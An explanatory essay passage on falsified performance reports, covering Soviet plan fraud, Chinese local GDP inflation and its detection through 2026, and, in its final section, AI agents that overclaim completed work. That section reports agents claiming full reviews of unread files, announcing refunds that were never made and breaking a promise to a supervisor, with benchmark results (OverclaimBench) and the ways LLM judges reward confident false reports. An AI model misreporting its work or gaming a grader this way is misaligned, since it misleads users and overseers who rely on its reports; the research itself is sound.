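Harrison supports the argument with a statistical test showing that ring sizes do not follow a log-normal distribution, a smooth curve with a long right tail. But the number of defendants is always whole, and more than half of the trials had one or two, so the test would probably have rejected a smooth curve even if rings of every size were equally likely to be caught.

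The idea is still reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Even a real shortage of medium-sized rings could mean that managers seldom formed them.

### The manager who minimises costs

Harrison offers two explanations of why managers cheated as much as they did. In one, each manager decides independently how to meet the plan at the lowest cost. Production takes effort, and so does deception, because the manager has to forge papers and win people's cooperation. The manager chooses real output *x* and false output *λ* so that

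x + λ = plan

and the last real unit costs as much as the last false one. If they cost different amounts, the manager could save effort by replacing some of the more expensive kind with the cheaper.

Suppose the director of the factory with a plan of 1,000 pumps makes *x* pumps and invents *λ*. The last real pump costs 0.03 × *x* roubles of effort, and the last false one costs 0.97 × *λ*. The director makes 970 pumps and invents 30, because the last pump of each kind then costs 29.10 roubles. This mixture costs 14,550 roubles of effort in total, compared with 15,000 for making all 1,000 pumps.

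The example also shows how the director responds to changes:

| Change | Real pumps | False pumps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 970 | 30 |
| Plan rises to 1,100 | 1,067 | 33 |
| Poor supplies double the cost of production | 942 | 58 |
| Stricter checks double the cost of deception | 985 | 15 |

In this example, the false share stays at 3 percent when the plan rises, as Nove's law requires. Grossman's objection is stronger when a factory is close to its maximum output. If the factory cannot make more than 970 pumps, the director has to report 130 false ones to meet a plan of 1,100.

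In this model every manager lies a little, on the assumption that reporting one pump that was never made brings almost no guilt or fear of investigation. A director with a strong conscience, or one who feared any investigation, might not tell even that first lie. Harrison cites experiments by Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely which suggest that most people are comfortable with small distortions and resist larger ones, which fits what the émigrés described.

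Once the model includes the ratchet effect, it also explains why so many false claims were barely above 100 percent of plan. Two Leningrad breweries made such claims in 1960. According to Harrison, one bought 1.7 million roubles' worth of malt from the other and sold a similar quantity back, and both counted the sales. They also reported some unfinished barley as finished. Together, these tricks added only 1 or 2 percent to their quarterly results, but that took both breweries just over 100 percent.

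### Managers who copy one another

If managers were acting independently, we would expect them to cheat more in bad years than in good ones. Harrison could not match the three waves to changes in economic conditions, and the largest came during steady growth. It is also hard to see why 76 people in Mordovia would each have concluded that such a widely known fraud was safe.

In Harrison's other explanation, managers are unsure of the risks of cheating and learn from what others do. A director who sees neighbouring factories cheat without punishment may conclude that it is safe, even though the neighbours are only copying someone else. As evidence of similar behaviour elsewhere, Harrison notes that crime rates in American cities vary more than local conditions can explain, and that a study of Harvard business students found that about a third judged conduct largely by whether other people did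 it.

When managers copy each other's cheating, a small change in one manager can greatly change how many cheat. In a group of ten, one might cheat regardless, a second after seeing one person do it, a third after seeing two, and so on, until all ten are cheating. If the second manager instead needs to see two people cheat, only the first will cheat, even though just one manager has changed.

Harrison thinks stable growth in the 1950s made a wave of false reporting more likely. Planners became more willing to believe impressive claims, and managers worried less that a sudden shortage would expose them. Yet this risk was growing, because shops and factories could absorb a few missing deliveries but not thousands at once.

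Copying explains particularly well why each wave of fraud had its own methods. It is less clear that conditions had stayed the same. Khrushchev's meat campaign tripled some regions' targets, and managers would have lied more under those targets even without copying anyone. Around 1960, impossible targets probably created the need for fraud, while other people's apparent success made it look safe.

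### Performance pay and accounting fraud

Harrison obtained unpublished details of the PricewaterhouseCoopers survey that linked performance pay to accounting fraud. They show how many of the 2,614 firms that described their senior executives' pay fell into each group:

| Share of pay that depended on performance | Firms | Firms with accounting fraud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 499 | 6.6% |
| Up to half | 1,805 | 10.5% |
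| More than half | 310 | 15.5% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance alone. Harrison concludes that Soviet bonuses put most managers in the zone of higher risk. A typical director's bonus was 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, or 17 to 33 percent of total pay, which corresponds to the middle row. Only exceptional bonuses of 200 percent belong in the bottom row.

The survey asked whether a firm had experienced accounting fraud, not whether its highly paid executives had committed it. Large companies may be more likely to pay bonuses and also more likely to have an employee who falsifies accounts. They may also have better auditors, who find more of the fraud.

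In the survey, fraud affected 11.7 percent of firms that reported falling sales and 10.9 percent of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. This result also fits the cost-minimising model poorly. If managers lie more when production becomes harder, fraud should have been more common in the firms with falling sales.

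## Growth targets and falsified statistics in China, 1990s to 2026

After Mao's death in 1976, China gradually replaced its command economy with markets, but the central government still set targets for local officials and relied on them to report the results. The most important target was now growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the local economy produced in a year. Officials who met this target could hope for promotion.

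Parts of the old reporting system also survived. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, noted that many industrial enterprises still reported their output directly to the government, much as Soviet ones had.

### Promotion and growth

Regional governments carry out more than 70 percent of public spending in China, but the centre appoints their leaders. In 1998 the Communist Party's personnel department ordered that evaluations of local officials consider the speed of economic development and the growth of government revenue. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) suggests that this encouraged local governments to exaggerate their figures. The timing fits only loosely, because the provinces' combined GDP did not overtake the national figure until 2003. It was 4 to 6 percent lower than the national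 figure in the mid-1990s and about 6 percent higher by 2006.

Several studies have found that leaders who reported faster growth were more likely to be promoted. *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation* (Nian 2023) cites three of them and treats growth as the main measure of a local leader's performance. *Juking the Stats?* (Wallace 2014) is more cautious about the highest posts, where other research suggests that political connections, education and revenue collection may matter more than growth.

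Studies based on official growth figures cannot easily separate real growth from exaggeration. If the most ambitious officials also exaggerate the most, the party may be rewarding impressive reports rather than real growth, which would still give officials a reason to lie. Wallace points out that even if growth is only a secondary factor in promotion, officials may inflate the figures to improve their chances. Growth probably affects promotion, though the evidence is weaker for provincial leaders than for those below them.

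The growth figures look suspicious because very few provinces reported growth below their target and many reported growth just above it, according to a working paper by Zhang and colleagues described in Good Authority's *Here’s why it matters that China is admitting that its statistics are*. Soviet directors had similarly claimed 100 percent of the plan or slightly more. Some of the Chinese results may be real, because a governor who is about to miss a target can raise growth by building another road.

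Exaggeration also has a cost. Wei Xiong, who co-wrote Fan and colleagues' study of the famine, explains it in a comment published with Chen and colleagues' paper. In Xiong's model, a province collects taxes on its real output but owes the centre a share of what it reports:

money left = t × real GDP − c × reported GDP

Here *t* is the province's tax rate and *c* is the share of reported GDP it hands over to the centre. Suppose a province produces 1,000 billion yuan, collects 20 percent in tax and owes the centre 10 percent of reported GDP. The province keeps 100 billion yuan if its leaders report GDP accurately, but only 90 billion if they overstate GDP by 10 percent.

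Leaders who care most about promotion will accept the largest losses. Others may prefer to underreport. Some commentators think fast-growing provinces such as Guangdong do this to keep more of their taxes and to save some growth to report in a bad year, much as Soviet managers hid spare materials.

### How the national bureau corrected local figures

Local statistical offices formally belong to the National Bureau of Statistics, but local governments pay their staff and decide their promotions. Local leaders therefore regained much of the influence over statisticians that they had held in 1958. Nian describes leaders telling the statistical office to invent numbers or to count the output of local firms' branches in other places, and asking firms to overstate their income or to pay extra "tax" that the government later returns.

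The national bureau knows about this and calculates national GDP separately rather than adding up the provinces' figures. It uses the original survey data together with economic censuses, customs records, vehicle registrations and other sources. From 2006 its figure was about 5 percent lower than the provinces' total, with nearly all the difference in industry. Defenders of the national figures could therefore argue that the bureau had already removed the local exaggeration.

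This was a much better correction than Tan Zhenlin's discount in 1958, because the bureau had evidence besides the reports it was correcting. But the bureau may still have cut too little. The premier announces a national growth target in advance, and Xiong thinks the bureau may hesitate to publish a figure far below it. The bureau did not publish its corrected figure for each province. Xiong suspects, as do Chen and colleagues, that it did not want to confront provincial leaders, some of whom sat on the Politburo and far outranked its director.

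Other institutions had little chance to check the bureau's work. At the conference where Chen and colleagues presented their paper, the economist Eswar Prasad recalled a senior Chinese official who had calculated his own GDP figures and shown them to the government. Two weeks later the bureau wrote to tell the official that no other institution could legally collect GDP data.

### The admissions of 2017 and 2018

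On 17 January 2017 Chen Qiufa, governor of the northeastern industrial province of Liaoning, told the provincial legislature that cities and counties had falsified their revenue and other figures from 2011 to 2014. They inflated the province's revenue by around 20 percent, and some counties reported twice what they collected, according to Caixin Global's *Finance Ministry Calls Liaoning Data Inflation ‘Severe Breach of National Law’* (2017). The finance ministry condemned the fraud but praised the officials who had admitted it.

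The admission followed earlier reports of inflated figures. Fortune (2015) had reported that one Liaoning county overstated its 2013 revenue by 847 million yuan, or about 127 percent. An official in Heilongjiang, another northeastern province, had said that investment there was overstated by at least 20 percent, or nearly 100 billion yuan.

A year later, Inner Mongolia and Binhai, a development zone in Tianjin, withdrew much larger sums. The table shows their 2016 figures in billions of yuan. Inner Mongolia's totals are calculated from the amounts and percentages it withdrew.

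| | First reported | Withdrawn | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia, industrial output | about 725 | 290 | about 435 |
| Inner Mongolia, government revenue | about 204 | 53 | about 151 |
| Binhai, GDP | about 1,000 | about 335 | 665.4 |

Inner Mongolia had therefore claimed about two-thirds more industrial output than it actually produced. Ma (2018) reports that the region's government also stopped work on some railways and other subsidised projects.

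Much of Binhai's missing GDP may have been produced elsewhere. Caixin Global's *Officials Come Clean About Cooking the Books* (2018) explains that the zone had counted all the business of companies registered there, including work they did in other places. The national bureau had long required local governments to count only local activity. As with the meat that Riazan bought from its neighbours, the output was real, but two places could claim it. Tianjin's radio network announced the lower figure online and deleted the post a few hours later, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why Chinese officials are suddenly coming clean over cooking the books*.

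Officials can fake revenue, for example, by collecting extra tax payments and returning them later, much like the Soviet carousel. But invented revenue can't pay for schools, and a province that looks richer than it is can expect less money from the central government. Wu (2017), in *Liaoning admits to falsifying data*, reported that the National Audit Office found Liaoning's false figures had misled the central government's decisions and affected the money it transferred to the province.

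Changes in leadership help explain why officials in Liaoning confessed. The province's former party leader, Wang Min, had fallen in a vote-rigging scandal, and Chen Qiufa had become governor only in 2015. Caixin Global's *Liaoning Government Admits False Growth Data from 2011-14* (2017) notes that the admission followed the fall of many other officials in the province. Xiong observes that such confessions usually came after earlier leaders had lost power, and that they helped their successors obtain more money from the central government. The new leaders could blame their predecessors for the false figures and start from a lower base.

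For the same reason, the confessions may have been exaggerated. Liaoning's reported GDP fell about 22 percent from 2015 to 2016, but Chen and colleagues estimate that the 2015 figure was only about 9 percent too high. A recession in Liaoning explains some of the difference. Inner Mongolia's official figure, by contrast, fell 11 percent, less than the overstatement of about 15 percent that Chen and colleagues estimated.

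An honest figure also looks like a sharp fall when it follows an inflated one. Baotou, an industrial city in Inner Mongolia, admitted that it had inflated its revenue for 2016, so its honest figure for 2017, 13.76 billion yuan, appeared to be a fall of 49.3 percent. An official who wants to stop inflating figures has to explain such a fall, unless they can blame a predecessor.

Other provinces may have falsified their figures as much as Liaoning did. Asia Times (2017) mentions a Financial Times analysis of provinces that depended even more on commodities than Liaoning but had reported no similar downturn.

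### Checking GDP against tax records

Chen and colleagues tested whether the national bureau had corrected the local figures enough. They used value-added tax, which industrial firms paid at a standard rate of 17 percent on the value they added to their materials. Tax offices compared buyers' and sellers' records by computer, which made sales hard to hide. Local governments had little reason to overstate this tax because they had to pass most of it to the central government.

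If firms pay a steady share of their output in tax, tax revenue and output should grow at about the same rate. From 2009 to 2016, industrial tax revenue grew by about 5.3 percent a year, while official industrial output grew about 3.4 percentage points faster. Industry makes up roughly a third of the economy, so replacing its official growth with the growth in tax revenue lowers the estimate of national growth by about 1.1 points. Chen and colleagues then made similar corrections for wholesale and retail trade and for construction.

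| Estimate of average annual GDP growth, 2010–16 | Before removing inflation |
|---|---|
| Official | 11.50% |
| Industry corrected | 10.37% |
| Industry and trade corrected | 9.96% |
| Industry, trade and construction corrected | 9.65% |

By the last estimate, official figures overstated annual growth by about 1.8 percentage points. Over the seven years, this would have made the economy look about 12 percent larger than it was.

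Chen and colleagues accept that the bureau's corrections were roughly right until 2007 or 2008. They argue that local governments exaggerated more after that, and the bureau did not increase its correction to match. The defence of the national figures is therefore fairly convincing only for the earlier period.

The economist David Dollar objects that the government changed its tax policy around the same time. During the 2008 financial crisis, it restored tax exemptions for many exports, so industry could grow without paying more tax. Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using tax revenue before export refunds, but some firms in special zones never paid the tax.

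Dollar prefers their second method, which estimates later industrial output from its pre-2008 relationship with electricity use, rail freight, trade and other indicators. One version, without tax or satellite data, put official growth only 0.62 points too high. The two methods' results differ mainly for 2010 and 2011, when the tax method shows a large overstatement and the second method a slight understatement. For 2012–16, the tax method gives an overstatement of 1.3 points and the second method 1.0. Dollar concludes that growth was overstated by about 1 point a year, which is probably the safest estimate.

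The estimated overstatement could also be too small, because some local governments admitted to faking tax revenue and the estimate may include those false taxes. But Prasad thinks official statistics may miss part of China's fast-growing service sector, where value-added tax is harder to collect. That would make official GDP too low.

### Checking GDP against electricity use

In 2007 Li Keqiang, who was then running Liaoning province and later became premier, told American diplomats that GDP figures were "man-made". He preferred to look at electricity consumption, rail freight and bank loans. Railways charge by weight and banks charge interest, so both have a financial reason to keep accurate records.

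Wallace looked for signs of political manipulation in provincial GDP figures from 2000 to 2009. He subtracted each province's growth in electricity consumption from its reported GDP growth, then compared ordinary years with years in which the province changed its governor or party leader, when officials have most reason to impress their superiors.

The gap between GDP and electricity growth was about 1 percentage point larger in years with a new leader. If GDP and electricity both grew by 10 percent in an ordinary year, GDP might appear to grow by 11 percent in a year with a new leader. In quarterly figures, the gap was larger by 1 to 1.5 points or slightly more.

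The result is suggestive but not very strong, since it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level in three of the four annual models. Wallace also could not tell whether departing leaders exaggerated to win promotion or new ones did so to show a quick improvement.

Electricity use can also diverge from GDP without any falsification. Steel mills use far more power than offices, so a fall in steel production reduces electricity use much more than GDP. This could explain part of the national gap in early 2009, when electricity production fell by about 10 percent from a year earlier while official GDP kept growing. Wallace controls for industrial growth in the provincial study, but that figure comes from the same local governments. If they inflated it along with GDP, the control may hide some of the manipulation.

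His study also measures only the extra exaggeration in years with new leaders, so it can't detect a province that adds 2 points to its reported growth every year. Good Authority's *China inflates its GDP statistics* points out that his finding does not mean Chinese figures are biased over the long run.

### Checking GDP against night lights

Satellites photograph the light that towns and factories give off at night, and local officials do not control the images. Places generally become brighter as their economies grow. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared the brightness in these images with official GDP to see whether the relationship differed between democracies and autocracies.

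Martinez's study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. For the same increase in night-time light, autocracies reported more GDP growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so an autocracy that grew by 2 percent would report 2.7 percent.

The main objection is that how much light an economy produces depends on what kind of economy it is. A country that builds factories may brighten less than one that brings electricity to its villages, even if both grow equally fast. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez 2017), found that differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and the quality of statistics did not explain the result. The gap was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, which is hard to explain by lighting alone. For example,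 it was larger in years of low growth and before elections, and it grew after countries became ineligible for foreign aid and no longer benefited from looking poor.

The 35 percent figure is an average for many countries, so it is a poor measure of China's exaggeration. Applied to China, it would reduce reported growth of 10 percent to about 7.4 percent. Two other economists, Yingyao Hu and Jiaxiong Yao, used night lights to estimate China's growth without relying on Chinese data. A participant at the conference on Chen and colleagues' paper said that Hu and Yao's estimate of misreporting was roughly double the one from tax records.

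### Taking the figures out of local hands

The central government has tried to reduce local officials' control over the figures at several stages. Since 2012, larger firms have entered their results directly into an online database run by the National Bureau of Statistics, so local statistical offices can no longer change them. But firms still depend on local officials for permits, land and other favours, and those officials can tell them what to enter. Estimates by Chen and colleagues suggest that GDP growth remained overstated after the change, and Inner Mongolia was still inflating its industrial output in 2016.

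The evidence that independent inspectors help is stronger. In 2005 the national bureau placed survey teams in about 40 percent of counties to collect data on prices, household incomes and harvests. From 2009 it also used them to look for false statistics. The central government appointed and paid the teams, and they could report directly to it. Local leaders risked punishments from a warning to dismissal, even if investigators could prove only that they had failed to notice serious falsification.

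Nian used data from 2005 to 2018 to compare counties with and without teams, measuring exaggeration as the gap between GDP growth and the growth of night lights. Before 2009 the gap moved similarly in both groups. Afterwards it fell by 0.58 percentage points in the counties with teams relative to the others, about 5 percent of their reported growth.

Many of the teams had developed from rural survey teams that the government had assigned to counties at random in 1984. To check whether other differences between counties explained the result, Nian used only this random part of the assignment, and the result hardly changed. The reform did not change who held office, so the same local leaders seem to have become more honest.

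The effect was smaller where local institutions were weak, perhaps because leaders could interfere with the teams or persuade them to collude. It was also smaller among leaders with more to gain from promotion, as one would expect if leaders weigh gains against risks.

In 2019 the national bureau took over calculating provincial GDP. Provinces no longer controlled the figure most closely linked to their leaders' careers, which probably reduced exaggeration at that level. But the bureau still needs data from firms and local offices. The change also makes comparing provincial and national totals less useful, because the bureau now produces both, and their agreement may only mean that it has made them consistent.

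China amended its Statistics Law in 2024, but officials have continued to falsify figures since then. In its plan for 2026–30, which Xinhua reported in September 2026, the national statistics bureau promises more investigations and more publicity for serious cases.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In 2026 Beijing was running a campaign to give officials a "correct view of political performance". In June, *Just how far are China’s local officials going in falsifying performance data?* (Wei, 2026) described newly published cases as the clearest examples yet of what Beijing was trying to stop. In November, the party's discipline commission and a central office for reducing bureaucracy publicised three more cases, reported in Xinhua's *中央层面整治形式主义为基层减负专项工作机制办公室 中央纪委办公厅公开通报3起整治形式主义为基层减负典型问题* (2026).

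Cangzhou, a city in Hebei, set its counties excessive targets for outside investment and online sales. City officials often publicised the counties' progress but did not check whether the figures were true.

Suning county had to attract investors from other provinces. Shortly before assessments, its officials told local companies to sell tiny stakes to outsiders, some of whom paid only 1,000 yuan for 0.02 percent of a company. The county counted 17 such deals as outside investment projects between 2025 and August 2026. The companies and their out-of-province shareholders were real, but the deals brought in almost no new investment.

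In Qing county, officials told online retailers to exaggerate their sales and forged payment records for them. Investigators checked five of the larger retailers and found false reports at four. These firms were large enough to report regularly to the statistical authorities, but direct reporting could not prevent the fraud when local officials had forged the evidence. The county had overstated its online sales for the first eight months of 2026 at least threefold.

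The second case involved the postal company in Heilongjiang. Managers at each level raised the growth targets they passed down, and some branches had to compare their results every day. Branches discounted international parcels, disguised the discounts as agency fees, and recorded the full price as revenue. If a customer paid 80 yuan for a parcel with a list price of 100, the branch reported 100. This added 87.72 million yuan to reported revenue between 2024 and August 2026. Comparing the accounts with the cash received would have exposed the fraud, but counting parcels would not have, because the parcels were real.

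The last case was also in Baotou, where officials in one district let a company present gas pipe replacements it had already finished as a new project in May 2024. The district received 39.08 million yuan in government bond money for the work. City and district departments approved the application without noticing obvious forgeries, and nobody visited the site during the investment review. In September 2025 the district paid out 22 million yuan, partly to meet a target for spending the money.

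Nobody can tell from these cases whether falsification has become more or less common. The centre chose them as warnings, and the published reports do not give the number of places investigators checked or how many they found had reported honestly. More published cases could mean more fraud, better detection or more publicity. To measure a trend, investigators would have to check a random sample of counties in the same way every year.

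The cases show that officials were still falsifying figures in August 2026, and that some had switched to falsifying figures that are not used to calculate GDP. Central control over provincial GDP figures may therefore have reduced false GDP reports without removing the reason to falsify other figures. Cangzhou's city government, for example, was still setting impossible targets and rewarding counties for numbers it did not verify.

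The government has also increased the penalties for firms. From 1 December 2026, the authorities can publicly list a company for serious statistical dishonesty for up to three years instead of one, Xinhua reported in October. A listed company must wait a year before applying to restore its reputation, twice as long as before, and its name stays on the list while it appeals. This gives firms more reason to refuse when officials ask them to lie, although a retailer in Qing county would still have to refuse the local government that regulates it.

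## AI agents that report work they have not done, 2025–2026

A user told Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to check each of 80 files, flag any problems and fix what it could. The agent reported that it had finished all 80, but it had opened only 11. Nolan (2026) reports this second-hand in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, having heard it from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Researchers have since measured the same behaviour in a dozen models.

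An AI agent that says it has finished a task is making a completion claim. It is overclaiming if its transcript, which lists every file it opened and every command it ran, shows that it did not do the work it reported. A Soviet ministry had to send an inspector to learn what a factory had really made, whereas anyone with the transcript can check what an agent did. But users hand over long tasks to save time, and they mostly read the final report.

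### How a completion claim can earn reward

Developers train AI agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. A program can sometimes do the grading, for example by running tests on the agent's code. But no simple program can tell whether a security review was thorough, so the score may come from a person or from a second language model, called an LLM judge. If the judge reads only the agent's final message, it scores what the agent says it did without checking the work.

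Suppose an agent has to review 80 files, and a judge gives each attempt up to 10 points:

| Files reviewed | Files reported | Does the judge notice a false report? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | – | 9 |
| 11 | 11 | – | 3 |
| 11 | 80 | No | 9 |
| 11 | 80 | Yes | 0 |

If the judge catches a false report with probability *q*, false reports score 9 × (1 − *q*) on average. This is more than the 3 points an honest report earns, unless *q* is at least two-thirds. A judge that sees only the final message is very unlikely to catch two-thirds of false reports.

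Many training methods compare each attempt with the average for the same task. Suppose three attempts honestly report 11 files and score 3 points each, while a fourth falsely reports 80 and scores 9. The average is 4.5, so training makes the false report more likely and the honest ones less likely, although the agent did the same amount of work in all four attempts. Because training reinforces whatever scored well, the model does not have to weigh the risks of a false report as a factory director would.

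The grader also often gives one score for the whole attempt. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can reinforce intermediate behaviour that nobody has checked. If an agent does good work and then exaggerates it, training rewards the exaggeration along with the work.

One user described a situation very close to a production quota. A company measured its customer support agent by how quickly it resolved tickets, and the agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, found the account on Reddit, so nobody has verified it.

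### What LLM judges give credit for

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined two benchmarks in which a program checks the final state of a database. In tau2-bench, agents deal with simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. In AppWorld, they use personal apps for tasks such as sending payments. Advani defines a false success as a case where the agent claims to have finished a task but the database shows that it has not. An example would be an airline agent announcing a refund that was never made.

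False successes made up 45 to 48 percent of the failures in the airline and retail tasks. Across all three tau2-bench settings, the share ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for the reasoning model Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In AppWorld the share was 75.8 percent, counting only runs with an explicit verdict from agents that sometimes reported failure.

Advani then asked five LLM judges whether the tau2-bench agents had completed their tasks. Each judge was scored on how often it rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The best score was 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help.

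The judges relied heavily on confident wording. When Advani compared false successes with failures that the agent had admitted, the judges rated the admitted failures as less complete in roughly 70 to 82 percent of comparisons, although the agent had failed in both cases. An agent trained on these scores would do better by claiming success. In AppWorld, where agents write no closing message, the judges instead tended to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success.

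The judges in this study date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may do better, though they can also be vulnerable. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers used 800 attempts at web tasks, rewriting the agents' reasoning but leaving their actions unchanged. This raised the rate at which judges passed failed attempts by up to 90 percent. Inventing signs of progress raised it more than changing the style of the reasoning did.

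*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which judges preferred persuasive answers with no information about the task in less than 1 percent of comparisons. A false report probably has to sound like a plausible account of the particular job to earn credit.

In Advani's telecoms results, by contrast, only 3 percent of failures were false successes, perhaps because the simulated customer could check whether the phone worked. A Soviet factory waiting for steel provided a similar check on its supplier. This explanation is uncertain because Advani found only 15 false successes in this setting and the tasks differed in other ways.

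### Does training on these scores increase false claims?

The most direct statement about cause comes from OpenAI, whose o3 model, released in 2025, sometimes made false claims about its own actions. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. This is important evidence because OpenAI could see its own training data, but it is an explanation after the fact rather than an experimental result.

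In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that did not include safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences.

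The researchers then gave the copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool. Breaking the promise let the model finish the task. The table shows how often the models broke it.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewarded completion | Documents said the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

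The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model much more responsive to what it had learned about the grader. The tendency to follow the grader also increased across 14 coding tests, although the evidence was mixed on two of the four main ones. But the dishonest statement in this experiment was a promise rather than a claim that work was finished, and the results do not show what o3's original graders had rewarded.

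Systems optimised for a judge's scores have also learned to add empty assurances. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a model that predicts what software tools will return to an agent. Yang and colleagues report that the model learned to insert statements of success into its predictions, which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. They also mention SALMON, an assistant trained with AI feedback, which began adding comments that its own answers were helpful or perfect.

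*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar case that involved no training of the model itself. A program that automatically rewrote an agent's instructions found that the LLM judge favoured certain keywords, so it made the agent begin every explanation with boilerplate full of them.

None of these studies compared the completion claims of two copies of the same agent, one trained with scores on its final message and the other with scores on its transcript. Smyth and colleagues say that testing whether training pressure causes overclaiming was beyond the scope of their work. The conclusion that grading reports increases false completion claims is therefore still an inference, but the evidence for it is fairly strong.

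### OverclaimBench

Researchers first studied false reports by giving agents impossible tasks. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files, and compared the agents to employees who hide bad news from a boss. When agents could not open a file, they failed to report this in between 27.5 percent of cases (GPT-4.1) and 97.5 percent (Kimi-k2). Some agents invented the contents of a file they could not download and saved them under the requested name.

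Strict answer formats, such as multiple choice, made the problem worse, perhaps partly because they leave no obvious place to report a broken tool. The 11 models are now old, and broken tools are unusual.

Smyth and colleagues published OverclaimBench in September 2026 to find out what agents report when they could have finished the work. It has five tasks: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a software release check, a review of mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team's next few weeks. Each requires the agent to review between 100 and 519 files and write a short report, which should explain what the review covered. Each of the main commercial models can handle all the text in a task's files at once.

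The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line unique to that file. An LLM judge then compared the agent's report with the list of covered files and sorted incomplete reviews by whether the report admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or claimed a complete review. The researchers called the last two groups misleading.

They ran each of 12 models 20 times on every task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

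| Model | Covered every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
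| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| All models | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80.4% |

The agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9 percent of runs, and 80.4 percent of those incomplete reviews were misleading. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them. Claude Opus 5 was more honest in one of its proof reviews, explaining that it had read 74 proofs line by line and that the unread ones were the main gap in its report.

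Even the complete reviews were often shallow. Among the runs that covered every file, 17.8 percent read less than half of the lines.

The researchers planted one to four serious defects in each set of files, such as full card numbers stored in a billing system. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted they had skipped files missed 76.8 percent, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

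These rates do not apply to agents' work in general. The researchers chose large, complicated sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. They also used an LLM judge to classify the reports. It gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1 percent of the incomplete runs, which shows consistency but not accuracy. Unlike the judges in Advani's study, however, it had a list of the files the agent had not read, so it did not have to rely on the agent's own report.

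Some of the tested models already have successors. Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, OpenAI has released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, and Google has released Gemini 4. The September results do not show whether these newer models report their work more accurately.

### False claims in real software projects

Yang and colleagues compared the claims in 435 reports by coding agents with the record of the work. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between software developers and agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.2 percent). Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

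This study, published in November 2026, is the newest of the main ones, but researchers first described SWE-chat in April, so many of its agents are probably older than those in OverclaimBench. The developers may also not be typical, because they had agreed to publish their logs.

Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They sorted the claims into four categories and eleven subtypes. Some claims belong to more than one subtype, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

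| Category | Share of claims | Subtypes (number of claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Claiming that unfinished work is complete (110); claiming that the software handles conditions it does not (71); treating a partial result as proof that something works (56) |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Results of checks (21); actions taken (13); quantities (11) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Unsupported causes (25); incorrect technical rules (17) |
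| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Wrong object (13); wrong version (12); wrong source (3) |

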